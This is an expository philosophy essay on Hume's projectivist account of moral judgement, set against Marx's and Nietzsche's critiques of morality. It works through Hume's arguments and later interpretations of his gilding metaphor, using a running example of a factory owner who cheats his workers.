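# Hume's projectivism about morality, compared with the critiques of Marx and Nietzsche

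## What the three critics set out to explain

Projectivism about morality is the view that people who call an act wrong are treating a feeling of their own as a quality of the act. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume (1711–1776), the Scottish philosopher and historian. In the following century, the German writer Karl Marx (1818–1883) explained moral ideas by the interests of social classes, and his compatriot Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) explained them by the psychology of the people who had first needed them.

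Suppose someone reads that a factory owner paid his workers less than he had promised, and says it was wrong to cheat them. Why does she say this?

Hume would look for the answer in the reader. She pictures the workers without enough money, feels some of their distress, and feels disapproval of the owner. Then she talks as if the wrongness were part of what he did, just as the false entry in the wage book was.

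Marx would ask what the rule against such cheating does for the society that teaches it. The rule requires owners to pay the agreed wage but permits the agreement itself, under which, on Marx's analysis, the owner already keeps part of what the workers' labour produces. The rule therefore benefits the class that owns the factories, and Marx would expect people in such a society to find it obvious.

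Nietzsche would point to a history she does not know she has inherited. He thought that long ago, people who could not strike back at their masters took revenge in their minds by calling the masters evil. In his view, her readiness to side with the injured party against the powerful one is a late product of that hostility.

None of the three doubts that the owner underpaid. Nor has any of them, so far, told her whether she ought to condemn him.

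Hume set out his account in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He recast it in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), which he thought "incomparably the best" of all his works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*. He was arguing against moral rationalists such as the English clergyman Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), who held that we can tell right from wrong by reason alone. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3, Hume says they believe in "eternal fitnesses and unfitnesses of things" that are the same for every rational being and bind even God. On this view, a person could work out that it is wrong to withhold a promised wage, much as they could work out that the two sides of an equation do not balance.

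Marx wrote about morality in passing, from *The German Ideology* (1845–46, with Friedrich Engels) through *Capital* (1867) to the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875). He argued against philosophers who thought ideas drive history, and against fellow socialists who based their case for socialism on justice. Nietzsche's main works on the subject are *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) and *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He criticized Christian morality, its secular heirs, and Arthur Schopenhauer's attempt to found ethics on compassion.

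### What is right, and what a moral claim is

The reader who condemns the factory owner has answered a question about what is right. Someone else might disagree, arguing that the workers had broken their side of the bargain, and the two could debate this without asking what wrongness is. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of whether moral claims state facts, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. Hume makes the same distinction when he writes that everyone agrees ingratitude towards parents is a horrid crime, especially when it ends in their death. "The question only arises among philosophers" whether we discover the guilt by reasoning or feel it.

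According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume's contemporaries were arguing about both how people find out what is right and what the obligation to do it rests on. Clarke thought people find out by reason, while the Irish-born philosopher Francis Hutcheson thought they do so through a moral sense, a capacity to respond to character and conduct with approval or disapproval. Some writers, such as the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, thought the obligation rests on the will of God. The answers can vary independently. God's will might create the duty to pay wages even if we learn of that duty through reason. Hume agreed with Hutcheson on both questions: we become aware of good and evil by feeling, and moral requirements bind us because of the kind of creatures we are.

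Philosophers now use "moral realism" for the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist will say that if the owner acted wrongly, he would still have acted wrongly even if everyone in town, including the workers, had come to approve of it. A realist can still count the workers' misery among the things that made the cheating wrong, even though misery is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) suggests a similar allowance for an act that is wrong because of the pain it causes. Some philosophers use "realism" for the weaker view that moral judgements aim at truth and are often true, whether or not their truth depends on attitudes. The encyclopedia uses the word only for the stronger view, which is also the one Hume and Clarke disagree about.

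An error theorist agrees with the realist that moral judgements are sincere claims about the world, but thinks they are systematically false because they ascribe properties that nothing has. The view is usually compared to atheism. An atheist takes "God exists" as a sincere claim about the world and rejects it, and an error theorist does the same with "stealing is wrong". John Mackie, the Australian philosopher who gave the view its best-known modern defence in 1977, conceded that it conflicts so sharply with common sense that it "needs very solid support".

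Noncognitivists think the reader was never making a claim of that kind. On their view, moral judgements express attitudes rather than state beliefs about facts. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed in 1936 that a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" might as well have said "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. The second version has no predicate, so there is no puzzle about which property it names. This view is easily confused with subjectivism, which holds that the speaker reports her attitude, so that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Such a report can be false, since she might be lying or mistaken about her disapproval, whereas an expression of attitude, such as a groan at the news, is neither true nor false.

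More recent noncognitivists have tried to restore the use of "true" for moral judgements. If calling a claim true does little more than assert it, anyone entitled to say that stealing is wrong is equally entitled to say that this is true. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn has built on this idea in his quasi-realism, an attempt to justify speaking of moral truth while holding that moral judgements express attitudes.

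A debunking explanation, by contrast, explains why people hold a belief in order to take away their reason for holding it. Leiter (2005), in *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion*, gives a political example in which citizens call a tax on inheritance immoral. The suspicious explanation is that heirs have no moral claim on the money, and that the ruling classes benefit when everyone else believes that heirs do. One could accept this and remain a realist about the rest of morality. Saying that heirs have no moral claim even sounds rather like a moral verdict. An error theorist rejects the belief about inheritance along with all other moral beliefs, and does not need to explain who benefits.

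### Shape, colour and vice

Hume drew on the physics of his day to explain what sort of thing vice is. Vice and virtue, he wrote, "may be compar'd to sounds, colours, heat and cold", which modern philosophers took to be perceptions in the mind. He was referring to the distinction between primary and secondary qualities. Galileo, Descartes and Hobbes made early versions of it, and Robert Boyle and John Locke were prominent among those who developed it, as the handbook chapter *Primary and secondary qualities* recounts.

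Size, shape, motion and position are primary qualities, and some writers add number and solidity. Colour, taste, smell, sound and warmth are secondary. Primary qualities are, roughly, "real objective properties of objects" (*Primary and Secondary Qualities in Early Modern Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). Locke's example was a grain of wheat. However often you divide it, each piece still has some size and shape.

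The same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, though it can hardly be both. A fire warms a hand at one distance and hurts it at another. Nobody supposes that the pain is in the fire, so there seems little reason to suppose that the warmth is. Descartes had already listed pain with light, colours and smells, in a passage that UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* reproduces. The natural conclusion was that the fire has particles in motion, and that the felt warmth is their effect on us. Hume did not fully accept this doctrine. Earlier in the *Treatise* he examined the reasons for it and found only one satisfactory, that these impressions vary while the object seems to stay the same.

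Secondary qualities can be understood in two ways, and the difference will matter for morals. Locke thought of an object's qualities as powers to cause ideas in our minds, as Pomona College's notes on the distinction explain. Smith (1998), in *Primary–secondary distinction*, similarly defines a secondary quality as an object's disposition to produce a certain sensation in a perceiver. On this view, a ripe tomato in a dark cupboard is still red because it would look red in daylight. But when Hume states the modern doctrine, he describes colours and other secondary qualities as "nothing but impressions" in the mind that resemble no quality of the object, which means that nothing in the cupboard is red.

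The same two accounts can be given of vice as of red. If vice is a power to arouse disapproval in people like us, the owner's conduct has that power, and the reader says something true when she calls it wrong. If vice is only the disapproval, she mistakenly attributes her own feeling to the conduct. Hume's comparison alone does not settle which account is correct.

### A list without Hume

In the 1960s the French philosopher Paul Ricœur grouped Marx and Nietzsche, but not Hume, with Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, as a "school of suspicion". He thought all three had decided to treat consciousness as a whole as "false" consciousness. Raynova (2024), in *Friedrich Nietzsche, der "Meister des Verdachts"*, points out that Michel Foucault also wrote a text on "Nietzsche, Freud, Marx" in which he speaks of suspicion, but Ricœur's label caught on.

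Ricœur (1966), in *L'Athéisme de la psychanalyse freudienne*, describes the illusion these writers wanted to expose as a meaning that people produce without knowing how to interpret it, which makes it neither an ordinary mistake nor a deliberate lie. The critic has to decipher that meaning, working more like a philologist with a text than like a physicist. Ricœur adds that each writer also wanted to give back to human beings a power they had lost to something above them. He includes Ludwig Feuerbach, the German critic of religion, in the same group, so its membership was never quite fixed.

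Hume might not belong with Marx and Nietzsche. On his account, the reader who projects her disapproval onto the factory owner is not hiding a shameful motive, and no class or priesthood need profit from what she does. Hume also rejected a suspicious theory of morals, that of the Dutch-born satirist Bernard Mandeville, who had argued that politicians foisted the ideas of virtue and vice on people to make them easier to manage. Hume replied that if people had no moral sentiments to begin with, no amount of praise for heroes could have given them the idea of virtue.

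On the other hand, projection is also a Freudian idea. Ricœur places it at the centre of Freud's theory of illusion, in which desire projects the source of its prohibitions and consolations into a higher world. Hume, too, was deeply suspicious of religion. Westphal (1987), in *Taking Suspicion Seriously*, separates atheists who object that there is too little evidence from atheists who ask what motives lead people to believe and what conduct their belief excuses. He finds both approaches in Hume. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), Hume turned from religion's foundation in reason to its origin in human nature, where he found mostly fear and hope, such as dread of future misery, terror of death and appetite for food. Believers flatter a powerful being to get what they want and, on Westphal's reading, hide the flattery from themselves. He concludes that Marx, Nietzsche and Freud "carry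 out this Humean project unrelentingly". That claim is about religion, though, and Hume could still have been less suspicious of morality.

Whether Hume practised suspicion depends on how it is defined. Leiter thinks that Ricœur misdescribed suspicion by setting it apart from causal science. For Leiter, suspicion essentially means explaining conscious life by its real causes and thereby contributing to a critique of what people consciously believe. Hume explained moral judgement by its causes, so he seems to fit this definition. In *Reframing the Masters of Suspicion*, Dole (2018) proposes that a suspicious explanation of a large-scale social phenomenon must posit hidden factors and also carry a negative ethical charge. Hume fits this definition less well, because a person can learn that her disapproval grew out of sympathy and feel no shame about it.

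Hume may be missing because his critique of morality is the mildest of the three, or because it is the most radical and goes too deep to look like unmasking.

### Three measures of a radical critique

A critique can be radical in at least three ways. Its depth is the kind of fault the critic finds, its scope is how many values it reaches, and its practical effect is how much it would change the way people live.

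Criticisms of religion can differ in depth, scope and practical effect. A scholar who shows that a monastery forged a relic makes a shallower criticism than an atheist, who thinks there is no God to worship. Depth can be hard to rank, however, because it is not obvious whether a false belief is more seriously flawed than one that people hold only because it keeps someone in power. Scope is easier to rank, since a critic of prayer attacks nearly all religious practices, while a critic of indulgences, the pardons that the medieval Church sold, attacks one. A deeper criticism may have less practical effect. An atheist may keep attending church for the music and change nothing, while a reformer who never doubts that God exists closes the monasteries and lets the monks marry.

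## Hume's argument that moral qualities come from feeling

Hume's case for tracing vice to a feeling starts from a claim about motives. People's opinions about right and wrong affect what they do, he thought, and reasoning by itself does not. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume draws the conclusion in a few lines, which philosophers now call the influence argument:

1. Moral judgements can influence people's passions and actions.
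2. Reason alone cannot influence passions or actions.
3. Something that has such an influence cannot come from something that has none.
4. So people do not arrive at moral judgements by reason alone.

Hume uses "reason" to mean the discovery of truth and falsehood, either by working out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or by inferring facts from experience. The word "alone" matters because he never denied that we need reason to judge well. The reader who condemns the factory owner had to use reason to work out that the owner broke the agreement.

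Hume appeals to ordinary life to support the claim that moral judgements influence action. Parents and preachers would be wasting their time if morality made no difference to conduct, and people do hold back from acts they think unjust. The claim is only that moral judgements have some influence, so someone can think cheating is wrong and still cheat, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

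### Whether reason can move anyone to act

Hume supports the claim that reason alone moves nobody in the previous book of the *Treatise*. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he considers two kinds of reasoning and argues that neither moves us by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer, but the total matters to him only because he wants to pay what he owes and go to market. Reasoning about causes also depends on a desire. If I want a piece of fruit because I expect it to taste good, and you convince me that it will taste foul, I stop wanting it. Your reasoning changes what I do only because I already care how fruit tastes.

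Hume's other argument is that reason deals with what can be true or false, and a passion can be neither. A belief is true or false because it represents something. Hume says that anger represents nothing, just as being thirsty or over five feet tall represents nothing. This is why he notoriously remarked that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. He meant that the preference involves no mistake in reasoning, not that it is excusable.

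This second argument is weak. Anger at a friend is about what the friend did, and according to UC Davis' notes on the *Treatise*, Hume himself holds that pride, love and hatred are directed at objects. Even if a passion cannot be true or false, a true belief might still cause one. In *Hume*, a chapter on Hume's ethics, Millican finds the argument's logic unclear. He points out that Hume thought beliefs influence the passions and that, on Hume's own principles, only experience can show us what causes what. If so, we cannot settle what reason can cause by defining reason. Millican suggests that the argument merely separates finding out what is true from deciding what to do, and he thinks Hume probably dropped it from his later works because he had seen its problems.

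Hume kept the conclusion, however. In the *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), he repeated that reason, in the strict sense of judging truth and falsehood, can never be a motive "of itself". He supported it there with roughly the point about the merchant and the fruit, that facts don't motivate us unless we care about them.

A rationalist will reply that recognizing some facts is enough to motivate us. Clarke thought that God's will always follows what is just and good, and that rational creatures are obliged to govern their own wills by the same rule. On this view, an employer who sees clearly that he owes a wage already has a motive to pay it. He may pay every Friday and notice no feeling at all. Hume answers that some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason, and that we know them "more by their effects" than by how they feel. But the effect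 in this case is the payment, which the rationalist attributes to reason, so we cannot tell who is right by watching the employer.

Hume makes the point another way in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to the second *Enquiry*, where he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Reasons have to stop somewhere, and Hume thinks they stop at something we simply like or dislike. A rationalist can accept that reasons end without accepting that they end in feeling. Proofs in geometry end in axioms, but that does not show that we accept the axioms because of a feeling. Hume would say that an axiom does not move anyone to act, but the rationalist disputes that.

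The claim that moral judgements influence action is also ambiguous. People who learn by reasoning that a well is poisoned will not drink from it, because they want to live. Perhaps the belief that cheating is wrong keeps an owner honest in the same way, because he wants not to do wrong. Moral judgements could then influence action and still come from reason. To rule this out, Hume needs the stronger claim that a moral judgement moves people without a separate desire. Philosophers now call this kind of view internalism, the view that anyone who recognises an obligation has at least some motive to fulfil it. Hume's remarks about preachers and duty do not establish the stronger claim, since they fit the weaker one equally well. A rationalist can therefore reasonably resist his inference, although Hume believed nobody would deny that it was sound.

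### The oak and the sapling

Hume's next argument starts from what reason can discover rather than from motives. He says reason discovers only relations and matters of fact, so if we discover vice by reason, vice must be one or the other. He takes relations first because his opponents liked to compare morality with mathematics. Clarke held that denying that it is wrong to kill an innocent person is as irrational as denying that three times three is nine.

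Hume thinks only four relations allow demonstrative certainty: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in a quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All four hold between lifeless things as well as between people, and even among people none of them distinguishes vice. Returning ill will for kindness involves contrariety, but so does returning kindness for ill will, which we often admire.

Hume then asks us to consider an oak that drops an acorn, from which a sapling grows up underneath, becomes taller than the oak and kills it. The oak caused the sapling to exist, and the sapling caused the oak's destruction. The same relations hold when a child murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. If the relations are the same in both cases and only one involves vice, then discovering the relations is not the same as discovering the vice. In the *Enquiry*, Hume compares the young tree with the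 emperor Nero, who murdered his mother Agrippina.

Hume expected the obvious reply that the sapling did not choose to kill anything. He says that the child's will causes the killing, as the laws of matter do in the sapling's case, and that a different cause does not produce a different relation.

Hume offers incest as a closer comparison, because animals do have wills. We call it criminal in human beings but see nothing wrong with the same act in animals. Someone might object that animals are innocent because they cannot reason well enough to see that it is wrong. Hume replies, with an argument he considers "entirely decisive", that on this view the act must already be wrong before anyone sees that it is, so it should be wrong in animals too, although they would never know.

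A defender of Clarke has a good answer to the oak example. Clarke was talking about relations between rational beings, such as one person and another who has done nothing wrong. Hume himself insists that a moral relation would have to hold between an act of the mind and something outside it, not between two external objects. The sapling has no mind, so it cannot stand in such a relation to the oak, and the example cannot show that such a relation occurs without vice. The defender can even suggest a relation that holds for people but not for trees: killing someone whom you know to have given you life. We can discover by reason that a person has done this.

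Hume would then ask what makes that relation vicious. To answer that the killing breaks the rule of right would be circular. When Hume asks in the *Enquiry* what this rule is, his imagined opponent replies that reason determines it by examining the moral relations of actions. Hume also demands a proof that the relation would move every rational being who perceived it, which brings the dispute back to motives.

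Hume's comparison with animal incest supports his argument less than he thought. His charge of circularity works against people who say that reason only lets us *notice* a wrong that exists anyway. But a rationalist can reply that the ability to reason is part of what makes the act wrong. A dog cannot make a promise, so it cannot break one unknowingly. Similarly, incest between humans might betray a kind of trust that animals cannot have.

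Hume's oak example therefore does not refute Clarke, but Clarke still has to explain what unfitness is. Until someone does, calling wrongness an unfitness explains little, and Hume admitted that he could not refute a relation nobody had yet described.

Hume faced a version of the same difficulty himself. If virtue is whatever pleases us, a good bottle of wine should count as virtuous. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume answers that pleasures differ in kind. Wine and music both please us, but nobody calls the wine harmonious. Virtue and vice also lead us to love or hate people, or to feel pride or humility about ourselves. A rationalist may reply that if our feelings distinguish between a murderer like Nero and a tree, they must be responding to a difference that we can discover by reason. Hume could agree that we can discover by reason that Nero has a will and the tree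 does not, but he would deny that we can discover Nero's vice that way.

### What the observer of a murder finds

That leaves matters of fact. Hume asks us to consider an action that everyone agrees is vicious, such as wilful murder. Suppose a man poisons his brother for an inheritance.

Hume asks us to examine a vicious action "in all lights" and see whether we can find the fact we call vice. He says we will find "only certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts". If a man poisons his brother out of greed, a detective could establish his greed, his plan and his decision to put the powder in the cup. Hume's list oddly leaves out the brother's death, but he thought that we praise or blame actions only as signs of a person's character, as he says later in Book 3. Including the death would not change much, because it is one more fact the detective could record, and the brother might have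 died just as painfully of a fever without anyone having done wrong.

Hume continues that "the vice entirely escapes you" while you are considering the object. He means that the detective could finish his report without listing viciousness as a further finding.

Hume says you can find the vice only by looking into your "own breast", where you find a feeling of disapproval towards the action. This is also a matter of fact, but one that you feel rather than infer, and it "lies in yourself, not in the object". He concludes that when you call the action vicious, you mean only that your nature makes you feel blame when you contemplate it.

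Each of these steps goes further than the one before. Hume claims that the vice is missing from the act, but it may consist in all the facts taken together, such as killing a brother who trusted you, for money. In the same way, no single playing card is a flush, but five cards together can be. Hume came close to accepting this. In the *Enquiry*, he says that the crime of ingratitude is not any individual fact and "arises from a complication of circumstances". But he adds that the circumstances make up a crime because they arouse blame in a spectator. While the rules of poker determine which cards make a flush, he thinks that only our own reaction determines which circumstances make a crime.

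It also does not follow that vice *is* a feeling just because we need a feeling to find it. People often notice that milk has gone off because it disgusts them, but the sourness is still in the milk. Hume can answer that a chemist could find the acid without feeling disgust, whereas nobody has found the vice without feeling disapproval. This answer depends on his earlier claim that we cannot find vice in the act by reason.

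The last step, about what we mean, is the hardest to accept. Suppose the reader says that the owner acted wrongly, and a friend of the owner says that he did not. If each is only reporting a feeling, both may be right, and they are not disagreeing. A few pages later, Hume writes that in feeling that a character pleases us in a particular way "we in effect feel that it is virtuous", rather than inferring its virtue from the pleasure. This sounds less like a report about oneself. Rachel Cohon, whose reading the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that Hume's moral judgements can be true or false because they state what pleases or displeases human spectators in general. On her reading, the owner's friend could be mistaken.

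### The circle, and what is left for reason

When Hume returned to the subject in the *Enquiry*, he put more weight on beauty. He says that Euclid explained every quality of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because beauty is an effect the figure has on a mind like ours, not a quality of the circle. An architect can describe every part of a pillar but cannot tell you which part the beauty is in. In the same way, the Roman orator Cicero can describe the cruelty of the governor Verres and the suffering of his victims, but if you feel nothing as you listen, it is useless to ask him where the crime is, or what has become of it some months later, when the thoughts and feelings of everyone involved have changed.

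Many people will find it easier to believe that a circle's beauty comes from feeling than that Verres's vice does. If you see no beauty in a circle, I may think you are missing something, but I will hardly think you have wronged anyone. Hume says only that moral beauty resembles natural beauty in many respects, and the comparison probably appeals most to people he has already persuaded.

Hume thought that reasoning establishes the facts we need for a moral judgment, but that the judgment itself comes from feeling. We need reasoning to find out who struck the first blow, or how a law will affect the people who live under it, and Hume thought that questions of justice in particular could require very accurate reasoning. But knowing that a law is useful will not make us approve of it unless we care about the people it helps. Someone studying a triangle uses the relations he knows to work out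 one he doesn't, whereas someone judging a killing must know all the relevant facts before he judges. According to Hume, he then responds to those facts with a feeling and does not discover anything further.

Hume illustrates this with two killings. Oedipus made a mistake of fact, because he didn't know that the man he killed, Laius, was his father. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her. We detest Nero because we have feelings about what he did that he had hardened himself against, not because he overlooked some relation that we can see.

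A rationalist would say that Nero did overlook a fact, namely that it was wrong to kill his mother. Hume shows how hard it is to say what sort of fact this would be once we have listed everything else Nero knew, but he does not show that there is no such fact.

### How sympathy produces the feeling

Hume uses sympathy to explain why the reader feels anything about the factory owner, who never harmed her. Sympathy, in his sense, is the process by which one person comes to share another's feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, so it is broader than pity.

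Hume explains how this works in *Of the love of fame*. We never perceive another person's feeling directly, but form an idea of it from its signs, such as a sad face, or its causes, such as an empty purse. Hume thought that an idea differs from the experience it copies only in being fainter. We are also very vividly aware of ourselves, and some of this vividness passes to our ideas of people who are connected with us because they resemble us, live nearby or belong to our family. Our idea of someone's feeling can become so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume says that watching the preparations for an operation, with the bandages laid out and the irons heating, would be enough to fill him with pity and terror.

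Shared distress becomes moral disapproval only when we consider somebody's character. An earthquake that ruined the workers would distress the reader too, but there would be no character for her to disapprove of. Hume argues in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that we consider how a character tends to affect people, share their pleasure or pain through sympathy, and so approve or disapprove of the character. We approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to other people or to the person who has them, so we can admire a stranger's skill in business even if we will never profit from it. We must also set aside our own interests when we judge a character, as we do when we respect the courage of an enemy we fear.

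Hume considers two objections. The first is that we sympathise more with people near us than with strangers, but we do not think a virtue is worth less in China than in England. He replies that we correct for distance by taking up a general point of view. The second is that a good man locked in a dungeon benefits nobody, but we think no less of him. Hume answers that the imagination passes easily from a character to the effects it would normally have. A well-planned house pleases us in much the same way, even if we know nobody will ever live in it.

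One of Hume's own examples raises a problem for the influence argument. He admits that a badly planned house may displease me on the owner's behalf even though I would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Sympathy can lead me to disapprove without making me willing to give up anything. If so, some moral feelings have very little influence on action. Hume can still say that moral judgements often influence people, but an internalist must claim that they always do.

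The details of Hume's account of sympathy may not matter much to the rest of his case. In the *Enquiry*, as Millican notes, Hume treated "humanity", or fellow feeling, as an observable part of human nature, and implied that he had been wrong to try to break it down into simpler principles. This change leaves moral feeling less fully explained, but it doesn't weaken his reasons for thinking that we need such feeling.

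### From feeling to projection

Hume's arguments about motives, relations and murder do not show that people treat their feelings as qualities of the act. Someone could agree that moral judgement depends on feeling but hold that everybody knows this, just as everybody knows that the pain of a burn is not in the fire. Hume's projectivism also requires the claim that we wrongly locate the feeling in the act, or at least talk as if it were there. The main evidence for this claim comes from two passages he published twelve years apart.

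The earlier one, from 1739, is about causes. When one billiard ball hits another and the second ball moves, we say that it *had* to move. In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, Hume asks where we got the idea of this necessity. In a single collision we see one ball touch the other and the other move, but we don't see any necessity. Watching a hundred collisions shows us nothing new in the balls, but after enough of them, when we see the first ball strike, our minds pass at once to the motion of the second. Hume says we feel this transition, and our idea of necessity is a copy of that feeling. We suppose that the necessity is in the balls because the mind has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects".

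The later passage comes at the end of the appendix on moral sentiment. Hume writes that reason shows us objects as they really are, with nothing added. Taste has "a productive faculty" and "raises, in a manner, a new creation" by "gilding or staining" objects with colours borrowed from our feelings. Here he does mean vice and virtue, as well as beauty.

Hume's account of causation, unlike his remark about gilding, identifies a general tendency of the mind that explains why the mistake, if it is one, comes so naturally. It also shows how much he can treat as independent of the mind. He expected people to ridicule him for making causes depend on minds, and he replied that the balls would go on touching and moving in the same regular order if nobody were there to think about them. He could likewise say that, in the factory owner's case, the false entry in the wage book and the workers' empty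 cupboards do not depend on anyone's disapproval.

But Hume's account of morals does not depend on his account of causation, so a reader can reject his account of causation and still find no vice in the poisoner apart from their own disapproval. Beebee (2007), in *Hume on Causation*, defends a projectivist reading of Hume's views on causes, largely by comparing them with his views on morals, where she thinks the reading has clearer support in the text. Other scholars think that Hume reduced causation to regular succession, or that he believed in real causal powers which we can never know. If his account of morals depended on his account of causation, these disputes would affect it too.

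Hume treats causation and morality somewhat differently. He assigns reasoning about causes to reason and moral judgement to taste. He also says that we have an idea of necessity, but when he discusses morals he speaks of feelings and never mentions an idea of virtue. Beebee thinks he should have allowed one. We can meet someone, feel nothing about her either way, and wonder whether she is dishonest, so we must be able to think about vice without feeling disapproval at that moment.

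Hume's few words about spreading and gilding are weak grounds for a firm interpretation. Millican doubts that scholars will ever settle how far Hume was a projectivist about morality, because the textual evidence is so thin and Hume probably never worked the question out in as much detail as they now do.

If Hume's arguments succeed, feeling is necessary for moral distinctions. A being who could reason perfectly but felt nothing could learn everything about the factory owner, including how much the workers suffered, but could not tell that what he did was vicious. The reader does have feelings, and it is a further question whether she is mistaken when she calls it vicious. She is mistaken if she is claiming, as error theorists think, that the wrongness is in the act whatever anyone feels. She might instead be expressing her disapproval, or saying truly that the act arouses disapproval in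 people like her. Hume wrote of "obscurity and error" when people place necessity in the objects themselves, but he did not use those words about the new creation of taste.

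## How projection would work and whether psychology supports it

Hume never explained what happens when the mind spreads a feeling onto an object. Spreading, gilding and staining are metaphors, since the reader's disapproval doesn't literally leave her head and settle on the factory owner. But projection has to turn her feeling into a judgement somehow, and the two are very different. Her judgement that the owner acted viciously has a subject and a predicate, which a feeling lacks, and she can reason with it. She can think that if he acted viciously he should pay a fine, before she has decided whether he did.

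The philosopher Barry Stroud pressed this problem in a 1993 essay titled after Hume's phrase about gilding or staining. He asked what we borrow from the feeling and what we then ascribe to the object. He considered two answers and thought neither could satisfy Hume.

### What the mind might spread

Projection can't plausibly consist in ascribing the feeling itself to the object. If it did, a person who calls a murder vicious would think that the murder feels disapproval, and a person who calls a painting beautiful would think that the painting is pleased. Nobody thinks either of these things, and a murder cannot have feelings. Stroud compares disapproval to pain, which nobody ascribes to the fire that causes it.

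Perhaps we instead ascribe to the object what the feeling is a feeling *of*. This works for shape. When you look at a ball, you have an impression of roundness, which is a property a ball can have, so you can think that the ball is round. If disapproval were an impression of viciousness in the same way, you could think that the murder is vicious. But you would need to understand what viciousness is to have the feeling, and spreading was supposed to explain how we come to understand it. Hume also seems to deny that such feelings are of anything, since he held that passions represent nothing.

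Hume can easily explain most false thoughts. We can think of unicorns because we have seen horses and horns, and unicorns might have existed. But on Stroud's reading, Hume holds that viciousness could never have been a quality of a murder itself, and that we have never come across this quality in anything else. We therefore have no parts from which to form the thought that a murder is vicious.

Shaw, in *Hume's Moral Sentimentalism*, rejects Stroud's projectionist reading of Hume and defends what he calls the "power" interpretation. If the reader thinks only that the owner's conduct has the power to make people disapprove, her thought is no more mysterious than the thought that pollen makes people sneeze. Stroud agrees that we can have such thoughts, but he points out that they involve no gilding, because they are ordinary truths about how people react. Anyone who holds that this is all we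 mean by "vicious" has no need of projection.

Boehm (2020), in *Hume's "projectivism" explained*, adds two difficulties for the view that we ascribe to an object what the feeling is a feeling of. First, Hume held that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. If we could clearly conceive of a murder as vicious in itself, such a murder would be possible, and on Boehm's reading Hume denies that it is. Second, the view might explain how we think about vice or beauty without explaining how we perceive them. Boehm can imagine her dog with a giraffe's markings, but that does not explain how we could perceive a quality in an object that lacks it.

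### Faces in the moon

Hume believed that people sometimes ascribe feelings to things that have none. In *The Natural History of Religion*, he observes that we find human faces in the moon and armies in the clouds. Unless experience and reflection correct us, we ascribe "malice or good-will" to everything that hurts or pleases us. Poets give feelings to mountains and streams, usually without believing they have any, but some people do believe in river-gods. Philosophers have credited lifeless matter with a horror of a vacuum. Hume thinks worshippers make the same mistake when they picture God as jealous and vengeful.

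Peter Kail drew a distinction in a 2007 book that helps to show what projection in moral judgement would involve. Coventry explains in her review of the book, *Projection and Realism in Hume's Philosophy*, that Kail separates feature projection from explanatory projection. In feature projection, a person attributes some feature of minds to something else. In explanatory projection, the world seems a certain way to a person because of something in her mind, and not because the world is that way. Someone who sees malice in a thunderstorm does both. Kail thinks both also occur in Hume's account of moral value, but one could accept the explanatory kind and deny that we attribute any feature of a mind to a murder when we call it wrong.

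Boehm argues that Hume cannot have meant that moral judgement is a kind of personification. Hume calls personification absurd and expects experience and reflection to cure us of it, but he never urges people to stop calling murder vicious. People who personify things also know roughly what they are doing. Someone who decides that the weather is spiteful because rain ruined their party will agree that they are attributing spite to the weather, but someone who condemns a murder will not agree that they are attributing disapproval to the murder.

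Some interpreters accept the absurdity. Edward Craig suggests that applying our feelings to objects may benefit us even if it is strictly incoherent, and Jennifer Marusic considers a similar view of Hume on causes. Hume offers some support in a note to the first *Enquiry*, where he says that we tend to suppose that lifeless bodies have something like the sensations we have when we push things or something hits us. But he says this about bodies in motion, not about crimes. The proposal also does not solve the main problem. "The murder is vicious" and "the murder feels disapproval" are plainly different thoughts, and saying that one of them is useful to have does not explain the difference.

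### Mixing feelings with sensations

Boehm finds material for a better answer in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, where Hume describes how passions combine. Hume compares ideas to solid bodies, which can lie side by side but keep each other out, whereas impressions (his word for both sensations and feelings) can blend completely, as colours do. Grief and joy can mix to produce fear or hope, depending on how probable the bad outcome is. Opposite passions sometimes destroy each other, like an acid and an alkali, and sometimes mingle without uniting, like oil and vinegar. When he discusses gambling, Hume mentions chemical preparations in which two clear liquids produce a third that is opaque and coloured.

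Boehm suggests that the spreading of a feeling works like the mixing of those two liquids. Her account of Hume's beautiful circle goes as follows:

1. You look at the circle and have a sense impression in which the figure already appears round.
2. The sight causes a feeling of delight, which by itself represents nothing.
3. The delight mixes with the sense impression.
4. The circle now appears beautiful, although neither ingredient had this quality, just as neither liquid had any colour.

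This avoids the nonsensical idea of a delighted circle, because the result is not the circle plus a feeling. It also explains where the judgement gets its subject and predicate. You could already see that the figure was round, and once the delight has dissolved into what you see, you can see in the same way that the figure is beautiful. Boehm can also explain why Hume thinks that beauty and vice could not exist in a world without minds, since such a world would have no feelings and no sense impressions for them to mix with.

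Hume's examples are mostly of passions mixing with other passions, whereas Boehm's model requires a passion to mix with a sensation. Hume's text allows this, since he says that impressions in general can unite, especially those that arise from reflection. Boehm concedes that Hume may not have had chemistry in mind when he wrote about gilding, and offers the model as one Hume could have used.

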